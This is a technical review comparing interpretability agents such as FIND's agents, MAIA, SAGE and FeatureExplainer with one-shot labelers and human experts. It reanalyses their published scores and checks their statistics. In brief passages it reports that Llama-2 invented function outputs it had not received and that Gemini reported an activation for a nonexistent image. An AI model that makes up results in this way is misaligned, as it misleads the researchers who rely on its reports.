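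GPT-4's tie on entity functions is weaker evidence against experimenting than it looks. GPT-4 scored 0.89 with the examples alone, and even the true descriptions scored only 0.98 with the judge, which left little room for improvement. If an agent used experiments to correct "transport" to "road transport", its description would be better, but its unit test score would reflect little of the improvement.

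We can learn little about experimentation from the Llama-2 results, because these models often made up a function's output instead of running the function. In a session on the journalism function, Llama-2 reported a score of 0.8 for "dog" before it had received any output. Both Llama-2 models averaged 1.4 exchanges with a function per session, compared with 2.1 for GPT-3.5 and 4.1 for GPT-4.

### What the ten examples gave away

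Of the ten fixed examples, two were related to the function and eight were distractors. They came from lists that people had written. The list for the climate function included "humidity", "temperature" and "atmosphere". A labeler given two such words with high scores and eight unrelated words with scores near 0 can name the concept almost at once. A person had already done the hard part, which was finding a word that the function responds to.

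So the gap between 0.56 and 0.89 comes mainly from better starting information and doesn't show that reading examples is a better method than running experiments.

The examples also removed most of the difference between the backbone models. On entity functions, GPT-4 scored 0.17 higher than GPT-3.5 when both worked without the examples, but only 0.01 higher when both started with them. A study that compared the models only without examples could easily credit GPT-4 with better reasoning about the evidence, when much of its advantage came from finding evidence.

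Fixed examples are a realistic advantage, however. For a neuron in a real network, top-activating examples provide the same kind of starting information, and nobody needs to know the answer beforehand. Schwettmann and colleagues suggest giving agents such examples as one tool among several, as Rott Shaham and colleagues later did with MAIA.

### Why agents that start from nothing miss narrow concepts

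Schwettmann and colleagues attribute the unaided agents' low scores to the breadth of their search. The agents tended to begin with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car". These words are a good start when the answer is road transport, but they don't help when it is arachnids or *The New York Times*.

Suppose that a function responds to 0.5% of words and an agent tries words at random. Each word misses with probability 0.995, so the chance that at least one of n words gets a response is

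P = 1 − 0.995ⁿ

If 0.5% of words trigger the function, an agent that tests 30 words at random has about a 14% chance of finding one that does. It would need to test about 600 words to raise that chance to 95%. For a broader concept that 5% of words trigger, 30 words give a 79% chance. Thirty is a realistic number for GPT-4 in this study, since it tested 25 words in the road transport session.

Intelligence helps less here than one might expect, because when every word in a query scores near 0, the agent learns only that those words are wrong. On the road transport function, "airplane" and "boat" scored about as low as "happiness", even though they are much more closely related to road transport. An agent that had tried only those words would have had no sign that it was getting closer to the answer.

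An agent could search systematically by listing about a hundred subject areas and trying one typical word from each, and FIND allows many words in a single command. This would probably have found most of the concepts, so the low scores partly reflect the search habits of 2023 models rather than a fixed limit on what agents can do. But a neuron in a real network may respond to something nobody would think to list, such as a particular misspelling. For such a neuron, it is still better to start by searching a large dataset.

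The relation functions support this explanation. The agent's instructions for these functions were to try "places, events, and people", and 15 of the 25 rules take a country, a city or a person as input. GPT-4 therefore had a good idea of which inputs to try, and it scored 0.78 without any examples, slightly above the 0.74 it reached with examples only.

### Testing a rule once it is found

After an agent has found a rule, it can choose tests that tell that rule apart from the alternatives. Two examples often fit several rules. In an invented case based on FIND's rule that turns a country into one of its neighbors, France → Spain and India → Nepal fit both "a neighboring country" and "a smaller neighboring country". Querying Portugal would distinguish the two, because its only neighbor, Spain, is larger. GPT-4's gain of 0.18 on relations probably came from tests of this kind, which a labeler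 given two informative examples and eight distractors cannot run.

Choosing tests should also help an agent find exceptions. Every exception to a country rule in FIND is a whole continent, so an agent that knows the rule can be sure of finding the exception in six queries by trying one country from each inhabited continent. By comparison, ten countries picked at random would include one from South America only 47% of the time, since the continent has about 12 of the world's 195 or so countries. Finding a narrow concept with no starting clue might take the agent 600 queries.

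The agents missed the exceptions in almost all cases, even though they had been told that some inputs might break the rule. Schwettmann and colleagues think the agents tested too few inputs. Missing an exception has little effect on the unit test score, because only two of the ten trials come from the exception, so a description that omits it can still score 0.8 or more. The 0.92 therefore measures how well the agents found the main rule. FIND gives no evidence that these agents were good at finding exceptions, although such agents plausibly could be.

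An agent can also run the right test and misread the result. In a session on one of the numeric functions, GPT-4 noticed that the output was 9.7 for low inputs and 0.7 for high ones, and tested every whole number from −50 to 50 to find where it changed. The output fell from 8.05 at 5 to 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7, but GPT-4 wrongly wrote that the fall takes place between −6 and 0. GPT-4's code matched the true function closely enough to count as a success for only 33% of the numeric functions.

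### Later tests on other kinds of target

These results come from models more than three years old, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of FIND's three conditions with a 2025 or 2026 model. Two later studies use other planted targets to compare tests the agent chooses with evidence it is given.

In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) tested how well GPT-4o could identify three kinds of target: short programs that operate on lists of numbers, rules that generate strings of letters, and equations that describe a shopper's preferences. GPT-4o received either up to 100 random examples, or ten random examples plus up to 50 queries of its own. It stopped improving at about ten examples when it had only random ones, but kept improving on all three kinds of target when it could make its own queries.

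For the string rules, the random examples were always allowed strings, but a query could also show that a string was forbidden. One rule produced some number of As, the same number of Bs and twice as many Cs. GPT-4o's first hypothesis was that the numbers of As and Bs could differ. It tested strings such as AABBBCCCC and revised the hypothesis when they turned out to be forbidden. A labeler given some forbidden strings in advance might also have found that the numbers must match.

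In other cases, the random examples already contained the answer. One program returned the third number in a list. GPT-4o wrote that the program sorts the list and returns the third-smallest number, although the first example it was shown refuted this. GPT-4o could have caught the error without more evidence by checking its explanation against the examples it had, and running a test is one way to make a model do that.

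Geng and colleagues tried to separate these two benefits by giving GPT-4o the inputs and outputs from its own experiments as ordinary examples to read. It did worse on all three kinds of target than when it ran the experiments itself. They conclude that part of the benefit comes from testing and refining one's own beliefs, as it does for people in similar studies. But GPT-4o read the examples without the written analysis that accompanied the experiments. When it analysed its results before choosing queries, its score rose from 43.4 to 50.8 on programs and from 24.1 to 34.7 on string rules, compared with choosing queries without any reasoning. Some of the apparent benefit of experimenting may therefore come from thinking for longer, which a one-shot labeler could also do.

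Choosing its own tests did not help GPT-4o at all on a fourth kind of target, the winning conditions of a board game. For each test, it had to set up a board, choose a move and predict the result. Geng and colleagues suspect that having so many steps kept it from designing useful tests. Entering a word into FIND is easy by comparison, while making a controlled edit to a photograph is harder than entering a word.

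*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on hidden programs that play games such as poker. The model had to write a program that makes the same moves as the hidden one. In the passive condition, it saw 20 new recorded games in each of five rounds and revised its program after each batch. In the active condition, it could also design up to five opponents per round to provoke informative moves. A third method selected among five programs that the model wrote from a single batch of games, which is close to a one-shot labeler that keeps its best attempt. The table gives the average distance between the model's moves and the target's, so lower is better.

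| Backbone | Best of five from one batch | Revision on recorded games | Revision with chosen opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

For GPT-5, nearly all of the improvement over the best of five came from seeing more games and revising its program, and very little came from choosing the opponents. Choosing opponents helped DeepSeek v4 Pro most, lowering its average distance from 0.26 to 0.20. It made almost no difference for Gemma 4 31B, and on one game it raised GPT-5.4-mini's distance from 0.21 to 0.32. Rahmani and colleagues ran each model only once per target in most of their tests, so the smallest of these differences may be noise.

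The recorded games already provided a lot of evidence, since the hidden program played many different opponents in them. When the evidence is ten words, two of which are relevant, an agent can learn much more by choosing its own tests. An agent may also beat a one-shot labeler because it revises its explanation several times. To check this, a study would have to let the labeler revise its explanation using new examples that it did not choose.

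## How did a vision agent do against human researchers with the same tools?

Eight interpretability researchers labelled a quarter of the neurons that the vision agent MAIA had described (Rott Shaham et al., ICML 2024), following the same instructions and using the same tools. FIND has no such handwritten explanations. The results were uneven, although Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA's descriptions are comparable to those of experts. People did better in the later layers of two of the three networks, and their labels were more useful for predicting how neurons respond to real photographs. MAIA did about as well as people on artificial neurons, but only about 21 of those neurons have human labels.

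### Eight researchers and one agent

MAIA ran on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images as input. It took its top-activating photographs from the ImageNet collection, generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and edited them with InstructPix2Pix. It could also prompt a second copy of GPT-4V, which was not shown its hypotheses, to describe the highlighted parts of an image.

The human experts received the same instructions as MAIA and wrote Python programs in a notebook with the same library of tools. They saw the same highlighted images and activation values, and wrote their descriptions in the same format. They used a median of 7 interactions per neuron, and as many as 39 for difficult neurons. Each neuron got one human label, so the study can't show how much two experts would have differed.

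The neurons came from three networks: ResNet-152, which classifies photographs; DINO, a vision transformer that learned without labels; and the image half of CLIP, which matches pictures with captions. Rott Shaham and colleagues picked 100 neurons at random from each network, with more from the later layers, where neurons tend to be easier to interpret. The human researchers labelled about 25 neurons per network and about 21 artificial neurons, or roughly 12 per researcher.

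The agent and the experts had the same tools and the same starting information, which removes two of the usual objections to this kind of comparison. It may still underrate the experts, who followed MAIA's procedure and might do better with their own. MAIA's instructions are to update the hypotheses only if new images produce higher activations than earlier ones. Someone who took this literally would ignore the most informative result in the dog-and-leash example, the fall in activation when the leash disappears. The study also counts interactions rather than hours, so we don't know whether anyone rushed.

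### Scoring the descriptions with new images

Rott Shaham and colleagues used a predictive score that works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a description and writes seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron strongly, and seven for unrelated, neutral images. For "intricate masks", a positive prompt might be "a Venetian mask" and a neutral one "a red bus".
2. The prompts from MILAN, MAIA and the human expert go into one pool, which makes 42 prompts for each neuron.
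3. Another copy of GPT-4 takes one description at a time and picks the seven prompts in the pool that fit it best and the seven that fit it least.
4. DALL-E 3, a newer image generator than MAIA's, makes the images. The neuron's average activation on each group of seven gives a positive and a neutral value for that description.

A good description has a high positive value and a low neutral one. The main text focuses on the positive values, but the difference between the two is often more informative. If a description's "positive" images activate the neuron no more than its neutral images do, the description fails to predict the neuron's behavior, even if both values are high.

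### Results by layer

Each cell in the table gives the positive value, then the neutral one. The second column shows the number of neurons the researchers sampled from the layer and roughly the number that people labelled. The averages are those Rott Shaham and colleagues reported.

| Layer, from early to late | Neurons (with human label) | MILAN | MAIA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet conv. 1 | 10 (2–3) | 7.23 / 3.38 | 7.28 / 3.53 | 7.83 / 3.16 |
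| ResNet res. 1 | 15 (4) | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.46 / 0.64 |
| ResNet res. 2 | 20 (5) | 0.98 / 0.92 | 1.02 / 0.90 | 0.83 / 0.95 |
| ResNet res. 3 | 25 (6) | 1.28 / 0.72 | 1.28 / 0.70 | 2.59 / 0.58 |
| ResNet res. 4 | 30 (7–8) | 5.41 / 2.04 | 7.10 / 1.74 | 7.89 / 1.99 |
| DINO MLP 1 | 5 (1) | 1.10 / 0.94 | 1.19 / 0.74 | 0.63 / 0.34 |
| DINO MLP 3 | 5 (1) | 0.63 / 0.96 | 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.55 / 0.89 |
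| DINO MLP 5 | 20 (5) | 0.85 / 1.01 | 1.33 / 0.97 | 0.84 / 0.84 |
| DINO MLP 7 | 20 (5) | 1.42 / 0.77 | 1.67 / 0.82 | 2.58 / 0.54 |
| DINO MLP 9 | 25 (6) | 3.50 / −1.15 | 6.31 / −0.81 | 8.64 / −1.06 |
| DINO MLP 11 | 25 (6) | −1.56 / −1.94 | −1.41 / −1.84 | −0.61 / −2.49 |
| CLIP res. 1 | 10 (2–3) | 1.92 / 2.16 | 2.10 / 2.07 | 1.65 / 2.15 |
| CLIP res. 2 | 20 (5) | 2.54 / 2.46 | 2.78 / 2.39 | 2.22 / 2.81 |
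| CLIP res. 3 | 30 (7–8) | 2.24 / 1.70 | 2.27 / 1.70 | 2.41 / 1.96 |
| CLIP res. 4 | 40 (10) | 3.56 / 1.30 | 4.90 / 1.39 | 4.92 / 1.29 |
| **ResNet average** | 100 (25) | 2.99 / 1.42 | 3.50 / 1.33 | 4.15 / 1.34 |
| **DINO average** | 100 (25) | 1.03 / −0.32 | 1.93 / 0.54 | 1.97 / −0.23 |
| **CLIP average** | 100 (25) | 2.79 / 1.74 | 3.41 / 1.75 | 3.29 / 1.89 |

Human experts have the higher positive value in eight of the 15 layers and MAIA in seven. MAIA's seven are all early or middle layers, where neither side's descriptions predicted much. In five of those layers, images meant to match the human label activated the neuron less than neutral images did. MAIA's positive images activated it more than its neutral ones, but by 0.45 at most. Neurons near the input often respond to edges, colors or textures, which appear in pictures of almost anything, so a prompt such as "a red bus" is probably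 a poor neutral test for them. MAIA's lead in these layers is therefore weak evidence of who understood the neurons better.

The later layers are a better test, because descriptions there do predict activations. People outscore MAIA by a wide margin in ResNet's res. 3 (2.59 against 1.28) and in DINO's MLP 9 (8.64 against 6.31). In res. 3, MAIA's positive value is the same as MILAN's, so MAIA's experiments seem to have added nothing there that this score could detect. The scores for CLIP's last layer are nearly tied, at 4.92 and 4.90.

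But each human score is based on very few neurons. In res. 3, about six neurons have a human label, and an activation 8 points higher in just one of them would account for the whole lead. Activations of that size are common in the next layer. In two of the DINO layers, the human score probably comes from one neuron.

The values are also raw activations, so neurons with a wide range count for more. Rott Shaham and colleagues checked this by dividing each activation by the neuron's 95th-percentile value, which they could do for ResNet and CLIP because activations there never fall below zero. They report the same trends, and MAIA does keep its lead over MILAN. But the differences between MAIA and people grow in opposite directions. People lead MAIA 2.34 to 1.63 on ResNet, while on CLIP MAIA scores 1.90 and people fall to 1.40, below MILAN's 1.53. With 25 neurons per network, such large changes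 from rescaling are a reason to distrust any fine ranking.

Besides MILAN, the study tested CLIP-Dissect, an older one-shot labeler that matches a neuron's activating images with entries in a list of words. It did about as well as MAIA on two networks. Its positive average was 3.37 on ResNet and 3.36 on CLIP, against MAIA's 3.50 and 3.41, and its neutral averages were lower. CLIP-Dissect had a slightly larger difference between positive and neutral averages than MAIA on both ResNet (2.23 against 2.17) and CLIP (1.81 against 1.66). MAIA was far ahead only on DINO, where CLIP-Dissect's positive average was 0.44. The main text compares MAIA with MILAN, which makes the advantage of experimenting look more general than it was.

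### The DINO averages do not match the layers

The printed averages for DINO suggest a tie, with a positive value of 1.93 for MAIA and 1.97 for people. The human figure doesn't follow from the layers above it. Each average should weight a layer by its number of neurons, and for people this gives

(5 × 0.63 + 5 × 0.55 + 20 × 0.84 + 20 × 2.58 + 25 × 8.64 − 25 × 0.61) / 100 = 2.75

The same calculation gives the printed 1.93 for MAIA and the right figure for MILAN. People's neutral average also differs from the printed one, at −0.55 instead of −0.23. MAIA's neutral average is printed as 0.54, but the calculation gives −0.22. For ResNet and CLIP, the method reproduces MAIA's printed averages exactly and people's to within about 0.1, as expected if a quarter of a layer is sometimes not a whole number of neurons.

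If the layer values are right, people lead on DINO by 0.82, more than their lead of 0.65 on ResNet. If the mistake is in one of the layer values instead, the lead might be smaller. In a separate experiment on the 25 neurons per network that people had labelled, MAIA averaged 1.98 and −0.23 on DINO, almost exactly the values printed as the human average. Someone may have copied MAIA's result into the human column, although this could be a coincidence.

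The ICML paper says MAIA is "often on par" with experts, and the February 2025 revision keeps both that phrase and the DINO averages. With the recomputed figure, MAIA is behind the experts on two networks and slightly ahead on one. Most of the human lead on DINO comes from about six neurons in MLP 9, so the correction casts doubt on "on par" but doesn't prove that people are better.

### Predicting responses to real photographs

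A second test is easier to interpret. Rott Shaham and colleagues gave crowd workers a description of a neuron and four sets of four ImageNet photographs. One set activated the neuron strongly and the other three were random. The workers had to pick the activating set using only the description, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Ten workers did this for each neuron that experts had labelled, 25 per network. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

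| Network | MILAN's descriptions | MAIA's descriptions | Experts' descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66.0 | 78.5 | 85.5 |
| CLIP | 57.2 | 65.2 | 69.6 |
| DINO | 48.0 | 67.4 | 81.2 |

The experts' descriptions scored highest on all three networks. On each one, MAIA's score was about three-fifths of the way from MILAN's to the experts'. Rott Shaham and colleagues comment on MAIA's lead over MILAN but not on the experts' lead over MAIA.

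The 95% margins are 4 to 6 percentage points if the 250 answers behind each figure are treated as independent. With those margins, the experts' lead is clear on DINO, borderline on ResNet and within the error on CLIP. The true margins are wider because ten workers answer about each neuron, and most of them will fail if its description is bad. Still, this test compares all three explainers on the same neurons and doesn't depend on the scale of the activations.

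The test also uses real photographs, whereas the predictive score uses generated images. This may partly explain why MAIA beats people on CLIP in the predictive score but loses to them in this test. MAIA spends much of its time searching for generated images with high activations, so its descriptions may suit generated images better. However, the differences on CLIP are small in both tests and could be due to chance.

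Both tests use random or unrelated images for contrast, so neither can show whether MAIA or the experts were better at finding conditions such as the leash.

### Artificial neurons with known answers

Planted targets can show this, at least in principle. Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial vision neurons from an object detector that searches for whatever a text prompt names. Each neuron returns the detector's confidence as its activation and highlights the object in the image. About half of the neurons respond to a single concept, such as stripes. The rest respond to either of two concepts, such as trains or musical instruments, or to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Each comes with 15 top-activating images from a collection of captioned web pictures, so MAIA and the experts could study it as they would a real neuron.

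Crowd workers then saw the true label next to two descriptions and chose the one that matched it better. For the label "tail", for example, the choice might be between "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals".

| Comparison | Share of choices for the first |
|---|---|
| MAIA against MILAN | 0.73 |
| People against MILAN | 0.83 |
| MAIA against people | 0.53 |

Rott Shaham and colleagues read the last result as a slight preference for MAIA, and print a 95% interval of ±0.001. That interval can't be right. People labelled a quarter of the 85 neurons, or about 21, and ten judges did each comparison. If each judge saw each neuron once, there were about 210 choices, and the usual formula gives

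1.96 × √(0.53 × 0.47 / 210) ≈ 0.07

The share could therefore plausibly lie between 0.46 and 0.60. An interval of ±0.001 would take nearly a million choices, which would have cost over $90,000 at the 10 cents workers received for each. The study doesn't report the number of choices, but its three printed intervals are close in size to the squares of the expected standard errors, so the team may have reported variances by mistake. Even ±0.07 is probably too narrow, because judges tend to agree about the same pair of descriptions. If they always agreed, the sample size would effectively be the number of neurons, and the interval would be about ±0.21.

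The other two results also seem inconsistent with a preference for MAIA over the experts. The experts beat MILAN by odds of nearly 5 to 1, and MAIA beat MILAN by odds of 2.7 to 1. If each explainer had a fixed strength, as in chess ratings, these odds would imply that MAIA would win only about 36% of its comparisons with the experts. But MAIA was probably compared with MILAN on all 85 neurons, while the experts were compared with it on only 21, and MILAN may have done unusually badly on those. Overall, the forced-choice test supports the claim that both MAIA and the experts beat MILAN, but it doesn't settle whether MAIA or the experts did better.

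A forced choice also can't show how often a description was correct. If MAIA writes "dogs" and an expert writes "pets" for the dog-and-leash neuron, one of them wins although both missed the leash. The shares are averages over all three kinds of neuron, so good results on stripes and pizza could hide poor ones on the neurons with a condition. Experiments should help most on those neurons, and a random quarter of the 85 would contain only four or five of them.

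### How much did MAIA's experiments add?

MAIA and MILAN run on different models, so MAIA's wins over MILAN don't show how much experimenting helps. A better test, which Rott Shaham and colleagues ran on the neurons that people had labelled, varies MAIA's tools but keeps the same backbone model. In one condition, MAIA could look at the top-activating photographs but couldn't generate images, which makes it close to a one-shot labeler on GPT-4V. In another, it could use only generated images. In a third, DALL-E 3 replaced Stable Diffusion as the image generator.

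The numerical results have three columns, headed "ImageNet", "SD-v1.5" and "DALL-E 3". The first must be the condition with photographs alone. The second could be the full agent with its usual generator, or the agent that had only generated images. The full agent is more likely, because the column's neutral values for ResNet (1.33) and CLIP (1.75) equal MAIA's averages in the layer results. The table below follows that reading and adds the human averages, with the recomputed values for DINO.

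| Network | Photographs only | Photographs and Stable Diffusion | With DALL-E 3 instead | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 / 1.54 | 3.56 / 1.33 | 4.64 / 1.53 | 4.15 / 1.34 |
| DINO | 1.48 / −0.37 | 1.98 / −0.23 | 1.88 / −0.27 | 2.75 / −0.55 |
| CLIP | 2.34 / 1.90 | 3.62 / 1.75 | 4.34 / 1.90 | 3.29 / 1.89 |

Being able to generate and test images raised MAIA's positive value by 0.03 on ResNet, 0.50 on DINO and 1.28 on CLIP. The gain is negligible on ResNet but large on CLIP, where MAIA's positive images scored barely higher than its neutral ones without experiments. If the second column instead shows the agent without photographs, the full agent still did better on average, since the paper reports that neither restricted version matched it. The figures have no error margins, and each is based on about 25 neurons.

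The paper concludes that MAIA works best when it starts from photographs and then tests generated images. This agrees with FIND, in which GPT-4 improved most when it started from examples. On ResNet, MAIA leads MILAN by 0.51 over the full sample, but experiments may account for almost none of that lead, since GPT-4V did nearly as well on ResNet with photographs alone.

With DALL-E 3, MAIA overtakes the human experts on ResNet and extends its lead on CLIP. Rott Shaham and colleagues infer that MAIA is limited more by the quality of its tools than by its ability to use them. That may be true, but there are two other reasons for the higher score. DALL-E 3 also makes the test images, so this version of MAIA worked with the same kind of images it was scored on. The experts also used the standard library, which generates images with Stable Diffusion, so the two sides no longer had the same tools.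 An expert with DALL-E 3 might have improved as much.

### Finding neurons that ignore the background

One other experiment in the study compared MAIA with a one-shot labeler on the same backbone, this time on a practical task. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a small image classifier on pictures of four dog breeds in which each breed usually appeared against one kind of background, such as snow or jungle. The pairings changed in the test pictures, so a classifier that had learned to recognise snow instead of the dog would fail.

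The team took the 50 most informative neurons in the classifier's last layer and asked MAIA which ones responded to a dog breed regardless of background. MAIA saw top-activating images only from the biased data, but it could generate images of the same breed in other settings. It chose 22 neurons, and the team trained a new classifier on those. To test the one-shot labelers, the team captioned all 50 neurons with MILAN or GPT-4V and kept those whose captions mentioned dogs rather than backgrounds.

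| Neurons in the new classifier | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.779 |
| 22 at random | 0.705 ± 0.05 |
| 22 with the usual statistical selection | 0.757 |
| 23 from MILAN's captions | 0.786 |
| 23 from GPT-4V's captions | 0.690 |
| 22 from MAIA's experiments | 0.837 |

GPT-4V's captions were no better than a random choice. MAIA runs on the same model, so its advantage of about 15 percentage points over those captions can't come from a stronger model. If the images that activate a neuron most all show one breed of dog in snow, they can't reveal whether the neuron responds to the breed or the snow, but testing it on a generated picture of the dog on a beach can.

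The comparison still isn't quite equal. MAIA was asked directly whether each neuron depended on the background, while the captioners only described what they saw, and a person then sorted the captions. GPT-4V might have chosen somewhat better if asked the same question, but the biased photographs contained little evidence to base an answer on. A statistical method that had a small balanced set of images, in which breed and background were unrelated, reached 0.865 with 22 neurons. MAIA came close without such a set. No human expert tried the task, so the result shows the value of experiments but not how an agent compares with people.

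### Where MAIA needed a person

Rott Shaham and colleagues say that MAIA needs human steering to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions drawn from small samples. In one session, it generated an underwater image that activated a neuron more than any of the top photographs had, then stopped testing and wrote a description that fitted only that image. More tests could have shown whether the neuron responded to something broader. MAIA's instructions may have encouraged this by telling it to update its hypotheses only on higher activations. The second copy of GPT-4V, which describes images without knowing the hypotheses, is meant to limit such bias, but it can't add tests that MAIA leaves out.

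Other mistakes come from the tools. Stable Diffusion may add a flag when prompted for a flagpole without one, or give an attribute to the wrong object. InstructPix2Pix has trouble with unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase. Rott Shaham and colleagues reduced the problem by telling MAIA to request replacements rather than removals, e.g. a plain shirt in place of a bowtie, but some edits still failed and led MAIA to the wrong answer. A person will usually notice the unwanted flag. The experts had the same tools, so spotting failed edits may explain some of their lead, though the study didn't measure this.

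The agent's underlying model mattered even more. When Rott Shaham and colleagues tried LLaVA-Next and Gemini 1.0 Pro, two other models of the time, both tended to describe the images instead of revising their hypotheses. They also copied experiments from the instructions. Gemini once requested a picture of a dog, then reported an activation of 14.21 for a nonexistent picture of a cat lying on the grass. The team therefore concluded that neither model could yet replace GPT-4V.

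### Later versions of the agent

MAIA's comparison with human experts used GPT-4V, and much stronger models have since appeared. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen and colleagues replaced GPT-4V with GPT-4o, which they describe as cheaper and better. Even so, MAIA returned no description on the first attempt for about 10 neurons in a ResNet-50 and about 20 in a vision transformer, and they had to run those again. Open models did badly as backbones because they wrote programs that didn't run, lost track of the images in a long prompt and accepted only one image at a time. *Beyond Top Activations* had people judge explanations from automated methods, so it doesn't repeat the comparison with experts.

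SAIA, the self-reflective agent from 2025, looks for the visual attributes that a whole model relies on, whereas the eight researchers described single neurons. *AnyBottle* uses MAIA to name individual concepts, but only after another procedure has reduced thousands of sparse-autoencoder features to a handful. MAIA costs far more per concept than a single-pass labeler, and the paper calls it impractical for the full set. None of this work shows whether a newer backbone would close the gap with experts. Finding out would require running a current agent on the neurons that people have already labelled. Preferably, each neuron would also get a second human label, so that the difference between the agent and an expert could be compared with the difference between two experts.

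## Do agents beat one-shot labelers on language-model features?

Agents that explain sparse-autoencoder features in language models usually outscore one-shot labelers, but they gain most on tests that resemble the ones they use to refine their explanations. SAGE, an agent from 2025, nearly doubled a one-shot labeler's score on such a test. On a test unlike those it used for refinement, it raised the average correlation only from 0.64 to 0.71. SAGE and the labeler both used GPT-5 and the same examples.

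Language-model features should suit agents better than the vision neurons that MAIA studied. MAIA relied on an image generator that sometimes produced the wrong image, whereas an agent studying a language model can write the exact test sentence and measure the feature's activation.

### How Delphi writes and scores a label

Delphi, an open-source library from EleutherAI, is the standard one-shot labeler for these features. It runs a large body of text through the model, collects passages where the feature activates, marks the words with the highest activations and asks a language model what they have in common. In one of EleutherAI's examples, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "more than meets the eye", which suggests the label "idioms". OpenAI's method used long lists of tokens and activations instead of marked words.

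Delphi then scores the label by detection and fuzzing. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires on "can't", but whose one-shot label covers negative contractions in general. To show how the two scores work, the table scores that label and the correct one on ten invented texts per test, five of which the judge should pick out. Each score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the judge's picks that are correct and R is the share of the five correct texts that it picks.

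| Test | The five texts to pick | The other five texts | "negative contractions" | "can't" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, random texts | contain "can't" | random, one with "don't" | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Detection, similar texts | contain "can't" | contain "don't" or "won't" | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Fuzzing | "can't" marked | contain "can't", but another word marked | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first test, the judge uses the broad label to pick six texts, five of them correctly, so P is 5/6 and R is 1. In the second, the judge picks all ten texts, and P falls to 1/2. Fuzzing doesn't detect the error, because "can't" is the only negative contraction in any of the texts.

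In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) test labels on texts similar to those that activate the feature. They found that automatic explanations tend to be too broad and to overlook polysemantic features. High scores can also be uninformative about the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), random baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a trained autoencoder.

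### SAGE's gains on two different tests

SAGE uses GPT-5 in several roles. GPT-5 first reads ten top-activating examples and proposes four explanations of the feature. It then writes a sentence that should activate the feature if a given explanation is right. After reading the measured activation, it accepts, rejects or rewrites the explanation, or keeps it and tries another sentence. A reviewer can ask for more tests up to three times before SAGE combines the accepted explanations into one.

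Han and colleagues tested 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three open models. The baseline was the one-shot method of Neuronpedia, a public website that displays features with their top examples and labels. They report using GPT-5 for both the agent and the baseline and giving both the same examples. Neuronpedia's stored labels would have made a poor baseline because they come from various models.

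They scored explanations on generative and predictive accuracy. For generative accuracy, a language model writes new sentences from the explanation, and a sentence counts as a success if it activates the feature at least half as strongly as the best of the ten examples. Predictive accuracy is the correlation between simulated and real activations on texts that neither method used. The table averages the published results over the three models.

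| Layer | Generative, one-shot | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, one-shot | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 11 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 23 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| **All** | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Generative accuracy is almost the same test that SAGE runs on its own explanations. In both, a model writes a sentence from an explanation and checks whether the feature fires. The test also penalises only labels that are too broad. If a feature fires on both "terrestrial" and "marine", the label "the word terrestrial" can still get a perfect score. One-shot labels are often too broad, so the improvement in generative accuracy is useful, but the gain of 0.07 in predictive accuracy is a better estimate of how much the explanations improved overall.

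Even that gain may not come entirely from experiments. SAGE's first prompt requires specific hypotheses, such as "English -tion suffixes" instead of "English words", and its final descriptions list exact trigger words. A one-shot labeler with the same instructions might also have written narrower labels. To separate the effect of the instructions from that of the experiments, Han and colleagues would have needed to score SAGE's first explanations before any testing, but they report no such scores. Individual results are also uncertain because they cover only ten features per layer and model and have no error margins. The paper's largest gain, 458%, is a rise from 0.12 to 0.67.

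Han and colleagues found that SAGE used about 26,500 tokens per turn. The team behind a later agent ran SAGE on 100 features and found that SAGE used about 800,000 tokens per feature.

### FeatureExplainer's four chances to win

FeatureExplainer, which tests each hypothesis on 12 predicted positives and 12 matched controls, scores its explanations on seven measures. These include detection, fuzzing, a judge model's rating and the difference in activation between the positives and the controls. The agent ranks competing explanations on each measure and averages the ranks. It then looks at where the explanation is weakest and revises it.

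In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, FeatureExplainer's backbone model wrote a baseline label in one pass from top-activating examples. FeatureExplainer then revised the label in up to four rounds, and the team counted how often each of the five labels ranked first. The last column averages the fourth revision's share of first-place rankings over the layers tested, as the published figures do for the others.

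| Backbone | Features | One-shot label first | Any revision first | Fourth revision first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% | 16.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% | 23.3% |

The first-place rankings don't establish the team's conclusion that refinement consistently beats the one-shot label, because each one-shot label was ranked against four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, each would rank first 20% of the time. With Gemini, the one-shot label ranked first almost exactly that often. With Claude, it ranked first for 10 of 60 features, compared with 12 expected by chance. With GPT-4o mini, it ranked first more often than any single revision.

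The revisions may still have produced some real improvement. Revisions of the same label tend to resemble one another, so they often do well or badly together. If all four were identical and no better than the original, the original would win half the time, not a fifth. So we can't tell from the win rates how much the revisions helped. A fairer test would have the one-shot labeler write five labels, select the best by the same seven measures, and compare it with FeatureExplainer's choice on new texts.

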